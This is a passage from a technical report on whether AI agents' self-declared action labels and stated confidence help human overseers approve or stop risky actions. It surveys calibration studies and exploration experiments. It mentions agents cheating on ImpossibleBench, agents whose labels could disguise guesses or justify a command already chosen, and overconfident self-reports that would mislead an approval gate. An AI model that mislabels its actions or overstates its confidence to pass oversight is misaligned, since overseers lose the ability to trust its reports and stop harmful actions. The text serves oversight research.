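
### Before the command, after it or in a plan

An agent can attach a label before it chooses a command, or after it chooses but before the command runs. The order matters because a language model writes its output in sequence, so each argument in a call can depend on the ones before it. In an example call from OpenHands, the risk rating comes after the command, which suits a rating that has to describe a particular command.

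A label of purpose, by contrast, seems better written before the command. If the agent writes "exploratory" first, it can still choose a command that only reads, whereas if it writes the label second, it may choose one to justify the command it has already written. In Monperrus's printed traces, the type comes before the command and the reason after it. The order may matter less for models that reason at length before they write the call, since they may have already settled on both the label and the command.

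A label can also come from a plan that covers many actions. *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for automated research that works on several ideas in parallel. One call to a language model gives each branch of the work two "explore" or "exploit" labels, one for the broad research direction and one for the idea within it. A second call then picks a direction and an idea that fit these labels. A branch can therefore exploit a promising direction while exploring an uncertain idea within it.

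Here the label shapes the choice and can't be an excuse for it. But the label covers a whole branch, which makes it much coarser than a label on each action. In a branch labeled "explore", an agent writes code, runs it and measures the result, and it may be sure about many of those steps. If an engineer approved a plan to "explore the billing failure", the same label could cover the restart at the end.

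Choi and colleagues report that AIM beat the strongest rival system by 1.6 and 4.9 percentage points on two groups of tasks. They compared whole systems, so we can't tell from the gain what the explore and exploit labels contributed.

A label written after the action can take the result into account, but it comes too late for an approval gate. At this stage, if an auditing model finds that the code implements a different idea from the planned one, AIM rewrites the recorded idea to match the code, so that the score applies to what the agent actually tried. This is sensible for research records, but for oversight it would remove the most useful evidence, because an engineer wants to know when an agent said it would only look and then made a change. EPISTEME therefore keeps the original declaration beside the observed effects.

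### The cost in tokens

Monperrus lists the tokens used on every call among the drawbacks of declarations. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that models read and write. OpenHands describes its risk field as having "zero overhead", meaning that it needs no extra call to a model, though the model still has to write the field.

Suppose that a type and a reason together take 50 tokens. Bobadilla and colleagues report a median of 8 calls per run for Qwen, so labeling every call would add about 400 tokens to a median run. About one run in twenty had 69 calls or more, which would add at least 3,450 tokens.

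In a long run, rereading declarations uses more tokens than writing them. If the harness sends the model the whole history with each call, the model reads the first declaration 68 more times, the second 67 more times, and so on. Over 69 calls, the rereading adds up to about 117,000 tokens, although providers often charge less for text they have recently processed. A bare label of 5 tokens would use a tenth as many, but it would leave out the reasons, which exposed nearly all the cheating on ImpossibleBench.

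Calculating confidence from outside can take even more compute. When a provider doesn't reveal word probabilities, Mao proposes generating each step several times, typically five to ten, and checking how much the versions agree. This multiplies the compute needed for the whole step, including its reasoning.

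## Whether stated confidence matches outcomes

Labeling an action "confident" is a forecast that it will turn out right, so anyone with a record of labels and results can check it. Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. If an agent gives many actions an 80% chance of success, about 80% of them should succeed. Discrimination measures how much higher confidence is for right actions than for wrong ones. An engineer needs calibration to estimate how many actions will fail, and discrimination to choose which ones to check.

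### Three measures

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort n forecasts into bins of similar confidence, such as 70% to 80%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its forecasts that came true:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |share rightₘ − average confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of forecasts in bin m, and an ECE of zero is perfect. ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins and tends to be too high when there are few forecasts.

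The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between each stated confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. If an action's true chance of being right is p and the agent states c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². This is lowest when c equals p, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning an agent can't expect to improve its score by stating anything other than its actual belief.

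For discrimination, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right action i has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong action j, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(cᵢ > cⱼ) + ½ × P(cᵢ = cⱼ)

AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a well-calibrated agent that halved every probability it stated would keep its AUROC but become badly calibrated. An agent that always stated its average success rate would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5.

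### Two hundred labeled actions

Suppose an agent labels 150 actions confident and 50 exploratory. Thirty of the confident actions are wrong, so 80% are right. Twenty-five of the exploratory actions are wrong, meaning that they didn't return the information the agent was looking for, so 50% are right.

The labels "exploratory" and "confident" have no numbers attached, so their calibration depends on how the engineer interprets them. The table compares two interpretations with an agent that always states the same number.

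| Confidence in each action | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Confident" means 80%, "exploratory" means 50% | 0 | 0.183 | 0.64 |
| "Confident" means 95%, "exploratory" means 50% | 0.11 | 0.199 | 0.64 |
| 72.5% for every action | 0 | 0.199 | 0.50 |

An engineer who reads "confident" as 95% can correct that figure from the log, and the labels will be as useful as before. No correction can make the statements of an agent that always says 72.5% useful, because they are the same for every action. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. In this example, the overconfidence of the 95% reading worsens the score by exactly as much as its ranking of the actions improves it.

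Now suppose the engineer has time to read only a quarter of the actions and picks the exploratory ones. These contain 25 of the 55 errors, while a random quarter would contain about 14. The labels therefore help, but the engineer still misses the other 30 errors, more than half, which are in actions labeled "confident". This can happen even when the labels are accurate, because a 20% error rate across 150 actions produces more errors than a 50% rate across 50. The missed errors may also be more serious, since an agent is more likely to call an action confident when it is changing something than when it is gathering information.

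### What counts as success for a single action

Stated confidence is harder to check for actions than for factual answers, because an action in the middle of a task usually has no answer key. If the payment job fails again after the restart, the engineer knows that something went wrong, but not which of the five actions caused it. A single mistake may also spoil three actions, since a misread log can lead to a wrong edit and then to a harmful restart. And a failed probe may have been a good choice, because looking for a log in a folder that doesn't exist takes a second and rules out the folder.

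Researchers therefore need a rule for assigning an outcome to each action, and different rules can give different results. For example, if an agent reads the log correctly but then edits the wrong file and the repair fails, reading the log could count as a success or a failure.

| Rule | An action is right if | Was reading the log right? |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited outcome | The whole task succeeds | No |
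| Local goal | It does what it was meant to do | Yes |
| Distance to the goal | It doesn't add to the steps that an expert program would still need | Yes, though a stricter version that demands progress might say no |
| Survival | The task can still succeed afterwards | Yes |

A language model can also judge each action in hindsight, like the annotator that sorted actions into critical, exploratory and noisy.

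The inherited-outcome rule is the easiest to apply because it needs only the final result. However, it treats confidence in an action as a forecast of the task's outcome. It also gives more weight to long runs, which often fail. Hathidara (2026) used this rule in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* for an agent doing simulated household chores. The agent succeeded in about 20% of its runs, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful runs.

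The survival rule comes closest to what an overseer wants to know, but nobody can check it during a run. Evaluators can estimate it by letting the agent continue many times from the same point, which is hardly possible if continuing means charging real payment cards.

Even accurate forecasts for single actions don't add up to an accurate forecast for the task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* shows this with two steps that both succeed if a coin lands heads. A confidence of ½ is perfectly calibrated for each step. Multiplying the two gives ¼, but both steps succeed half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, ½ is still calibrated for each, and the chance that both succeed is zero. In general, for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their outcomes:

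P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The figure of 86% for the restart in the payment job assumed that the diagnosis, the edit and the customer list were independent. For two steps at 95% each, independence gives 90.3%, while a correlation of 0.5 gives 92.6%. The difference grows over a long run. In the survey's household tasks, multiplying one agent's step success rates gave a 49% chance of 20 steps without a bad one, but the agent managed this in 62% of the runs that reached 20 steps. Multiplication also assumes that a bad step ruins the task, which isn't true of an agent that notices a wrong edit and corrects it before the restart.

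### Search results and code

The kind of tool an agent uses may affect how sure it is. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on factual questions from the NQ and HotpotQA collections and on mathematics problems from MATH-500 and AIME, an American school competition. The model answered them without tools, with a tool it had only been told about, and with a tool it had been trained to use. The tool was a search engine for the factual questions and a Python interpreter for the mathematics.

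The researchers then averaged the confidence the model stated on the questions it got wrong all three ways, where a lower average is better.

| Questions | Tool | Without the tool | Told to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Python | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
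| MATH-500 | Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and Python made it less confident in them. Both differences, between working without a tool and working with one after training, were statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues argue that search inflates the model's certainty because it returns noisy text, whereas running code returns a definite result that can expose a mistake.

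Part of this contrast may come from the subject matter, because each tool was used on a different kind of question. The measure also leaves out right answers, so a model that became less sure of everything would score better without getting any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The model may have had good reason to be less sure of everything, since its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 12.2% to 4.4% when it was only told to use Python. An average confidence of 0.868 is still very high for answers that were all wrong.

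The study scored only final answers, and the model did not rate its searches or code. If the effect carries over to actions, it would matter most just after exploration. An agent that has read several web pages about the payment provider might call its edit confident with less justification than an agent that has run a test. Xuan and colleagues group database queries with code, so by their account the query in the payment job should restrain the agent's confidence.

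### Confidence in each step

One experiment in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* comes close to testing the "confident" label. Two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, worked through household tasks in the ALFWorld simulation, with at most 50 steps per run. At every step, they stated the probability that the current action was right and the probability that the whole task would succeed. An action counted as right if it did not lengthen the remaining plan of a program that can solve the tasks.

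Both models were on average underconfident about single actions, Qwen by 23 percentage points in the first ten steps and 31 in the last ten, and Llama by 11 and 13. But in the last ten steps they overestimated their chance of finishing the task, Qwen by 42 points and Llama by 83. An engineer who saw only the word "confident" on a late step wouldn't know whether the model was confident about that action or about finishing the task.

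The models' confidence in single actions also didn't identify their mistakes. Qwen gave its first mistake in a run an average 86% chance of being right, and Llama gave its own 84%. Llama's average over all its steps works out at about 83% to 85%, so it was about as sure of its first mistake as of an ordinary step. In about six out of ten runs with a mistake, the agent got back to where it had been, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's ended in success, because the detour had used up steps. An overseer who relied on the agent to voice doubt would have had little warning of these mistakes.

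The number of steps taken so far predicted task success better than the agents' own forecasts did. The step count had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama, because successful runs tend to finish early. The agents' forecasts had AUROCs of 0.533 and 0.293, respectively. Llama's value is below 0.5, which means it tended to forecast a higher chance of success in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded.

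Llama's forecasts also show that good calibration can be of little use. Rescaling them using the outcomes of other runs cut the calibration error from 0.650 to less than 0.001. But the AUROC only rose to 0.498, because the rescaled forecast was nearly always about 11%. With these forecasts, Llama corresponds to the agent in the third row of the 200-action example.

Models that control robots show a similar gap between confidence in a movement and the chance of finishing the task. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran 500 simulated trials for each of 22 combinations of models and task sets. They measured confidence by the probability the model gave to its chosen movement, rather than by asking it for an estimate, and compared that probability with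 whether the trial succeeded.

In the six combinations first followed over time, calibration improved until about halfway through the task and then leveled off or got worse. Early on, the robot had observed little of the scene. Late in a failed trial, its confidence in its next movement could still be high even though the task could no longer succeed. In one trial, a robot that was supposed to put a wine bottle on a rack knocked the bottle over. Its confidence had dropped sharply before it reached the bottle, so a monitor with a confidence threshold could have stopped it in time. In another trial, though, confidence fell below the same kind of threshold during a successful grasp.

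This confidence depended partly on the wording of the instruction. When Zollo and Zemel averaged it over 20 rewordings, such as "grab the mug" for "pick up the coffee cup", one model's calibration error fell by up to about 40%. An agent's label might also change with the phrasing of the request, though they did not test labels.

### Knowing the task or knowing the attempt

An agent can forecast its success well for reasons that are of little use to an overseer. Hathidara had Qwen2.5-7B state its chance of eventual success at each step in ALFWorld, the TextWorld text adventures and the simulated online shop WebShop. Before training, the forecasts were close to random, with AUROCs of 0.517, 0.578 and 0.462. Training on recorded runs with a reward for accurate forecasts raised the AUROCs to 0.681, 0.722 and 0.850.

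However, a formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output reached AUROCs of 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, matching or beating the trained model everywhere except in the shop. When Hathidara removed what these two variables could explain, the trained forecasts still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, so the model had also learned something else.

In a further experiment, the agent trained while acting in ALFWorld, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the version of the reward. Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from the model learning that failure is the usual outcome. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the model's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

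Training also improved the ranking of early steps. Over the first three steps of a run, AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, and the 10% of these steps with the highest confidence led to success 56% to 66% of the time, up from 49%. But when Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 after it, with no significant gain. The agent had learned to recognize hard tasks earlier, but not to detect when an attempt was going badly. In TextWorld, it did get better at detecting failing attempts during the first few steps.

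A low forecast may correctly reflect how rarely agents repair payment jobs. The engineer probably knew that when assigning the work, and would rather find out whether this particular repair has gone wrong.

### Larger models

Several of these findings come only from small models. Xuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of tool on a model with 3 billion parameters, the excessive doubt about single actions appeared in models with 8 and 9 billion, and Hathidara trained models with 7 and 14 billion. But researchers have found overconfidence about whole tasks in much larger models as well.

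*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* compared Qwen2.5-32B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same 300 factual questions, which the models answered by looking up articles as they went. Gemini got more of them right, 72% against 66%, but its forecasts of success were worse calibrated, with an error of 0.248 against 0.125. Qwen's lower error partly hides mistakes in opposite directions. It was 17 points too pessimistic at the first step and 32 points too optimistic at the sixth. Gemini was too optimistic throughout.

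The gap is larger in software work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. For each task, another copy of the same model inspected the code and estimated the chance of success before the work began, again for the finished patch, and a third time with instructions to look for bugs.

| Model | Patches that worked | Forecast before the work | Forecast for the patch | Forecast after looking for bugs |
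|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The models were also poor at distinguishing their successes from their failures. For finished patches, the AUROCs were only 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. All three models did slightly better when they made forecasts before any patch existed, but with 100 tasks the differences were not statistically reliable. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch leads the model to underweight the difficulty of the task. In one case, the model put the chance of success at 45% because it lacked the exact name of a browser setting. After it was shown a reasonable-looking patch, its estimate was 82%, but the patch failed.

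Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed patches were success probabilities of 70% or higher. If a harness labeled patches with such forecasts "confident", most failed patches would get that label, as in the 200-action example.

Asking reviewers to look for bugs helped, but it didn't always make their forecasts better at separating good patches from bad ones. For the GPT model, it lowered the forecasts for good and bad patches by nearly the same amount. Rescaling the original forecasts would have reduced the calibration error more, from 0.42 to 0.01. For Gemini and Claude, forecasts fell further on bad patches, though again the sample was too small to be sure. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix that failed. The reviewer looking for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave the new field out, and gave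 the fix a 25% chance.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked agents to estimate their chance of success during the work. Claude's estimates fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but they fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Growing doubt during a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair is going wrong.

Kaddour and colleagues had a second copy of the model judge the work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had the working agent judge its own work after every tool call. They tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 programming tasks. All ten were overconfident, and models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident,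 whereas Kaddour and colleagues saw the opposite in Claude Opus 4.5. The two studies used different models, and an unfinished repair may also look worse to a reviewer than to the agent making it.

Experiencing failure did not eliminate the overconfidence either. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose jobs so that the model could do about half of them, and revealed the result after each accepted job. Every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%. Yet the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 turned down many more jobs by the end and earned more money. Their behavior became more cautious than one would expect from their stated estimates, so an approval gate based only on those estimates would have missed most of the change.

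These larger models are no longer the newest, and newer ones may be less overconfident. If stated confidence stays at 75% while the share of tasks solved rises from 30% to 80%, bad overconfidence becomes slight underconfidence. This wouldn't improve discrimination, however, because a model that gives the same confidence for every task has an AUROC of 0.5 regardless of how many it solves.

A model's accuracy on a knowledge test doesn't show whether its stated confidence matches outcomes. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. But accuracy counts only right answers, so it doesn't measure how sure a model was of its wrong ones.

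## Whether actions called exploratory are exploratory

An engineer can use calibration to test the label "confident" but not "exploratory", which is a claim about purpose. To check that claim, the engineer has to look at what the agent knew beforehand and what it did with the result. If the agent queried rows it had already read, the query was probably not meant to find anything out. The same may be true if the result made no difference to the agent's next steps.

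Researchers have mostly studied exploration in agents that don't label their actions, by watching what the agents do or by reading their reasoning.

### When an agent needs to explore

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an agent's situation to determine whether it should explore. Their agent moves one cell at a time across a grid map that it can't see. When it enters a cell, it learns which neighboring cells are open and whether the cell holds a task. Some tasks have prerequisites, which the agent learns about only when it comes across a task. It succeeds if it completes a particular goal task within a limited number of moves. The tasks have random names such as D7UX, so the model can't guess their order from general knowledge.

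A task is pending if the agent knows the task's location and has met its prerequisites but hasn't completed it. Whether the agent should explore, or exploit what it already knows, depends on which tasks are pending and whether any cells are left to visit. The payment job has rough equivalents of all four cases.

| The agent's situation on the grid | What it should do | A similar point in the payment job |
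|---|---|---|
| No task is pending | Explore | The agent has no idea why the job failed |
| The goal is pending | Exploit | The repair is finished and checked, and only the restart remains |
| Other tasks are pending, and there are no new cells to visit | Exploit | The agent has read everything and still has to make the edit |
| Other tasks are pending, and there are new cells to visit | Either | The agent knows that the address is out of date but has read only half the log |

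Park and colleagues wanted to count a move as an error only if no reasonable strategy would include it. Entering a new cell or completing a pending task is never an error. Any other move is an error if it doesn't bring the agent closer to at least one target, meaning a new cell, a pending task or both, depending on the case. But if there are targets on both sides, an agent could walk back and forth forever and always be approaching one of them. When there are several targets, the rule therefore also uses a score for the moves since the agent last made progress:

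S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of separate loops in the agent's path, e counts moves between the same two neighboring cells after the second such move, and n counts visits to the same cell after the second. A move that raises S is an error. The agent can look into a side corridor and come back without penalty. But if it starts in the middle of a corridor, steps one way, returns, steps the other way and returns again, the last step is an error, because it is the agent's third visit to the middle cell and raises n from 0 to 1.

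An error counts as an exploration error if the agent should have been exploring, and as an exploitation error if it should have been exploiting. If either would have been reasonable, the error counts as both.

The researchers tested 13 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Exploration error, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the models' success rates, and exploitation error for only 0.6%. This partly follows from the game's design, because an agent can't complete a task it hasn't found, and an agent that has found little has few chances to misuse what it knows.

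Some of the poor exploration happened because agents lost track of what they had already seen. In one experiment, the harness gave GPT-4.1 a running summary of the cells it had visited, the cells it could still visit and its pending tasks. The summary contained nothing new to the model, yet exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053 and the success rate rose from 63% to 93%. An agent that has lost track of where it has been could sincerely label a wasted step exploratory.

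The rule identifies wasted moves, but not the purpose of useful ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded on every map, but Gemini explored more in the second half of its runs. In one example, Claude avoided new cells even though going through them would not have lengthened its route. When an agent does pass through a new cell on its way to a pending task, it may be exploring the cell or just taking the shortest route. When exploring and exploiting are both reasonable, we can't tell the agent's purpose from its behavior alone, so a truthful label would add information.

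A real server nearly always has another log to read, so an agent with any possible repair in mind will usually be in the "either" case. A label can add the most information in this case, but it is also hardest for an engineer to check against the agent's situation.

### Agents that explore badly

Agents often settle on an early find. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a fixed number of queries in three search games. In the first game, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has one tall, narrow peak and seven low hills. In the second, it searches a tree in which some branches score well at first but then barely improve. In the third, it looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies as many hidden conditions as possible. The researchers compared the models with very simple programs. The program for the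 curve game spread 80% of its queries across the whole range and used the rest near the best point it had found.

With 48 queries, the programs reached 97%, 96% and 84% of the best possible score in the three games. GPT-5 reached 72%, 63% and 78%, and every other model also scored below the programs in all three. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have lowered its scores. But more reasoning didn't help the smaller GPT-5 mini, whose score on the curve fell from 77% to 58%.

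GPT-5's score on the tree rose from 63% to 94% when the researchers replaced one run of 48 queries with four separate runs of 12 and kept the best result. A single long run could have made all the same queries, so splitting the query budget can't help an ideal searcher. Splitting it presumably helped GPT-5 because each run was unaffected by the choices made in the others.

Models can also commit early when there are only two options. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model handed arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The model didn't know these rates, but it saw each agent's record before every choice. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model tended to choose the same agent nearly every time, often the worse one. Some wrong choices are unavoidable with a difference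 this small. Even if the model tried each agent 25 times, the better one would have the better record only about three times in four. But the models usually committed within the first few rounds, long before they had that much evidence.

An agent can also put too much effort into checking what it has already found. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) simulated a laboratory where an agent has 60 measurements to search 160,000 candidates for the one with the highest value. Most candidates don't work at all, and each reading is off by about 7%. Each measurement can test a new candidate or re-test an old one. The researchers used an artificial set of candidates and real data on proteins, including one called GB1, with the names scrambled so that the models couldn't recall the answers. The best candidate has a value of 8.76 on both scales below.

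| | Re-tests, artificial set | Value of final pick | Re-tests, GB1 | Value of final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The scripted rule makes small changes to its best candidate and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round. Karim and Keon chose that number afterwards to suit each set, an advantage the models didn't have. Even so, the first three models in the table clearly re-tested too much. They seem to have run out of ideas for new candidates. When the researchers offered them a list of ten untried candidates, they re-tested much less, and on GB1 the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek improved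 by more than three points. Giving them a summary of their readings hardly changed how much they re-tested, so keeping track of readings wasn't the main problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little on the artificial set, where in 78% of campaigns it had measured its final pick only once.

Labels would not have exposed either mistake. Karim and Keon use "explore" only for trying new candidates, but an agent also re-tests a candidate to get information, so both kinds of measurement are exploratory under the proposal. On GB1, DeepSeek tested an average of only 2.4 different candidates per campaign, yet it could truthfully have labeled every measurement exploratory. Similarly, an engineer who sees twenty queries in a row labeled exploratory has to read the commands to find out whether the agent is repeating one.

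### When the reasoning and the choice diverge

An agent can also work out that it should explore and then not do so. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized older model, choose among buttons with unknown average payoffs. They asked it to follow a standard rule that scores each button by its average payoff so far plus a bonus, which is larger for buttons the model has tried less often. In each of 64 games, the model made 50 choices, each time writing out the rule and calculating the scores before choosing a button.

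The model correctly calculated which button had the highest score in 87% of cases. After doing so, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button among those it had already tried, which means the one it should have pressed was new. If the harness had based its labels on the model's reasoning, it would have labeled these presses exploratory even though the model was choosing a button it had already tried.

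*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a different gap in five more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose batches of experiments, such as combinations of a solvent, a base and a temperature, and received results from existing datasets. To measure intent to explore, the researchers had GPT-5-mini rate how strongly the models' reasoning before each batch aimed at exploration, from 0 to 1. On one dataset, its ratings correlated at 0.84 and 0.71 with those of two other judge models.

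The researchers then compared the ratings with three measures of the chosen experiments:

- Novelty is how much an experiment differs from the most similar earlier one.
- Rarity is how seldom the model had used the same ingredients and settings before.
- Coverage gain is how many ingredients and settings the batch includes for the first time.

Exploration came up in 92% of the reasoning texts. But among models working without a statistical tool, the strength of a model's stated intention to explore had about zero correlation with how novel or rare its experiments were, and a weak positive correlation with coverage gain. A model can do the exploring it announced and still stay close to its earlier experiments, for example by trying a new solvent with the same base and temperature as its best experiment so far.

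Akke and colleagues conclude that the models sincerely intend to explore but aren't good at it. As evidence, they report that 94% of the exploratory hypotheses mentioned at least one ingredient or setting that the model then used. This test is easy to pass, because a hypothesis can mention several ingredients or settings, and any of the several experiments in a batch can use one of them. Better evidence is that the models used roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths of the options they said they wanted to explore, but only about a tenth to a quarter of those they said they wanted to avoid. So their reasoning guided their choices, though this doesn't prove that they were sincere.

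An added instruction to consider uncertainty as well as results changed none of the exploration measures, although a sentence telling GPT-4.1 to prioritize exploration had reduced its errors on Park and colleagues' grid. Giving the models a statistical tool and hiding the list of past experiments did bring their choices closer to their stated intentions. Seeing the earlier experiments seems to have led the models to choose similar ones, so an agent that can see a long history might sincerely label an action exploratory and still learn little from it.

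An agent's actions can also reveal information that its statements leave out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 30% chance of having the condition but chooses to treat only some of them. If the treated patients have the condition more often than the untreated ones, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability didn't include. The researchers found such discrepancies, though they were small for the strongest models. The study tested stated beliefs, not stated purposes. A model can also pass the test without being honest, for example by answering and deciding at random.

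### Testing an agent on the payment job

An agent can fail to explore when it should, explore without saying so, or describe a guess as exploration. The engineer could test for all three by running the agent many times in a copy of the payment system with fake cards, because a single run shows little about how it usually behaves.

The engineer can test whether the agent explores when it should by hiding a fact that matters. Suppose the log stops at customer 412, but the job had charged everyone up to customer 430 before it crashed. Only the database shows this, and an agent that restarts the service without querying it will charge 18 customers twice. In another version, the log ends with a complete list of charges, confirmed by the payment provider. The agent should query the database in the first version but doesn't need to in the second. The engineer needs both versions because an agent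 that queries out of habit would pass the first. Labels don't help here because an action the agent never took has no label, and the agent may sincerely call its premature restart confident.

An agent explores without saying so if, for example, it installs the package mainly to find out which version was there but labels the installation confident. To test for this, the engineer can add an outdated version number to the log in half the runs. In those runs, the agent already knows the version but still has a reason to make the repair. If it installs the package much less often than in the other runs, it had probably been doing so to learn the version, but if it installs it just as often, it was probably trying to fix the job.

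Guesses are harder to identify, because any attempted repair returns some information. If the agent changes the address and restarts the service, another crash at least suggests that the address wasn't the only problem. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, propose a useful criterion, which is that a curious agent "acts to learn rather than learning while acting". In their example, one agent tests its ideas about a new material in an arbitrary order. Another agent predicts what each experiment would show if each of its hypotheses were true, and then runs the most informative one. Both learn something, but only the second chooses its experiments for what they will reveal. (Amayuelas and colleagues' full definition of curiosity also requires the agent to keep what it learns outside the model's context window, which is more than a truthful label needs.)

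When an agent labels a restart exploratory, the engineer can offer a safer way to get the same information, such as a dry run that charges nobody. An agent restarting the job only to find out whether it still crashes should prefer the dry run. The engineer can also copy the agent's run just before the restart and return a different result in each copy, such as a clean start, the old error or a new one. If the agent was exploring, at least one result should change what it does next, so if it does the same thing every time, the restart was probably a guess.

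However, an agent can also fail this last test by looking for information and then ignoring it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agents saw the solution file in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, in over 90% of runs they saw documentation for a command that would return the solution, but they used the command in less than 7%.

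Some agents may have left the solutions alone because using them looked like cheating, but that wouldn't explain why, on a set of programming tasks, agents were also less likely to use a solution they had seen when the researchers gave them a separate tool for editing files. A habit of going straight to the edit would explain it. So if the agent takes the same next step whatever the restart returns, it may have disguised a guess as exploration, or it may have sincerely looked and then ignored what it saw. Either way, the engineer has no reason to allow a risky restart for what it might reveal.

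## How people respond to stated confidence and doubt

Even an accurate label matters only if it changes what the engineer approves. An engineer relies on an agent appropriately when they approve its right actions and stop its wrong ones. Approving a wrong action is overreliance, and stopping a right one is underreliance.

More trust reduces underreliance but increases overreliance, so it doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. In the calibration example, 30 of the 150 actions labeled confident were wrong, as were 25 of the 50 labeled exploratory. Suppose a right action gains 1 point if it runs, a wrong one loses 3 if it runs, and a stopped action scores 0.

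| What the engineer approves | Right actions approved | Wrong actions approved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 actions | 145 | 55 | −20 |
| 150 actions at random | About 109 | About 41 | −15 |
| The 150 actions labeled confident | 120 | 30 | +30 |

An engineer who approves 150 actions at random shows as much trust as one who approves the 150 labeled confident, but scores 45 points lower. If reassuring labels led the first engineer to approve everything, that engineer would show more trust but score even lower. If a wrong action lost only 1 point, however, approving everything would score 90, the same as following the labels.

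### Alarms that grade their warnings

Engineers who design alarms have long dealt with a similar problem. An ordinary alarm is either on or off, and when faults are rare, even a good alarm's warnings are usually false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions are wrong, and an alarm goes off for 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It goes off for 45 wrong actions and 95 right ones, so only 32% of its warnings are real. When fewer than half of an alarm's warnings are real, operators tend to respond slowly or ignore it, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Letting operators check the raw data first reduces the effect but takes time away from their other tasks.

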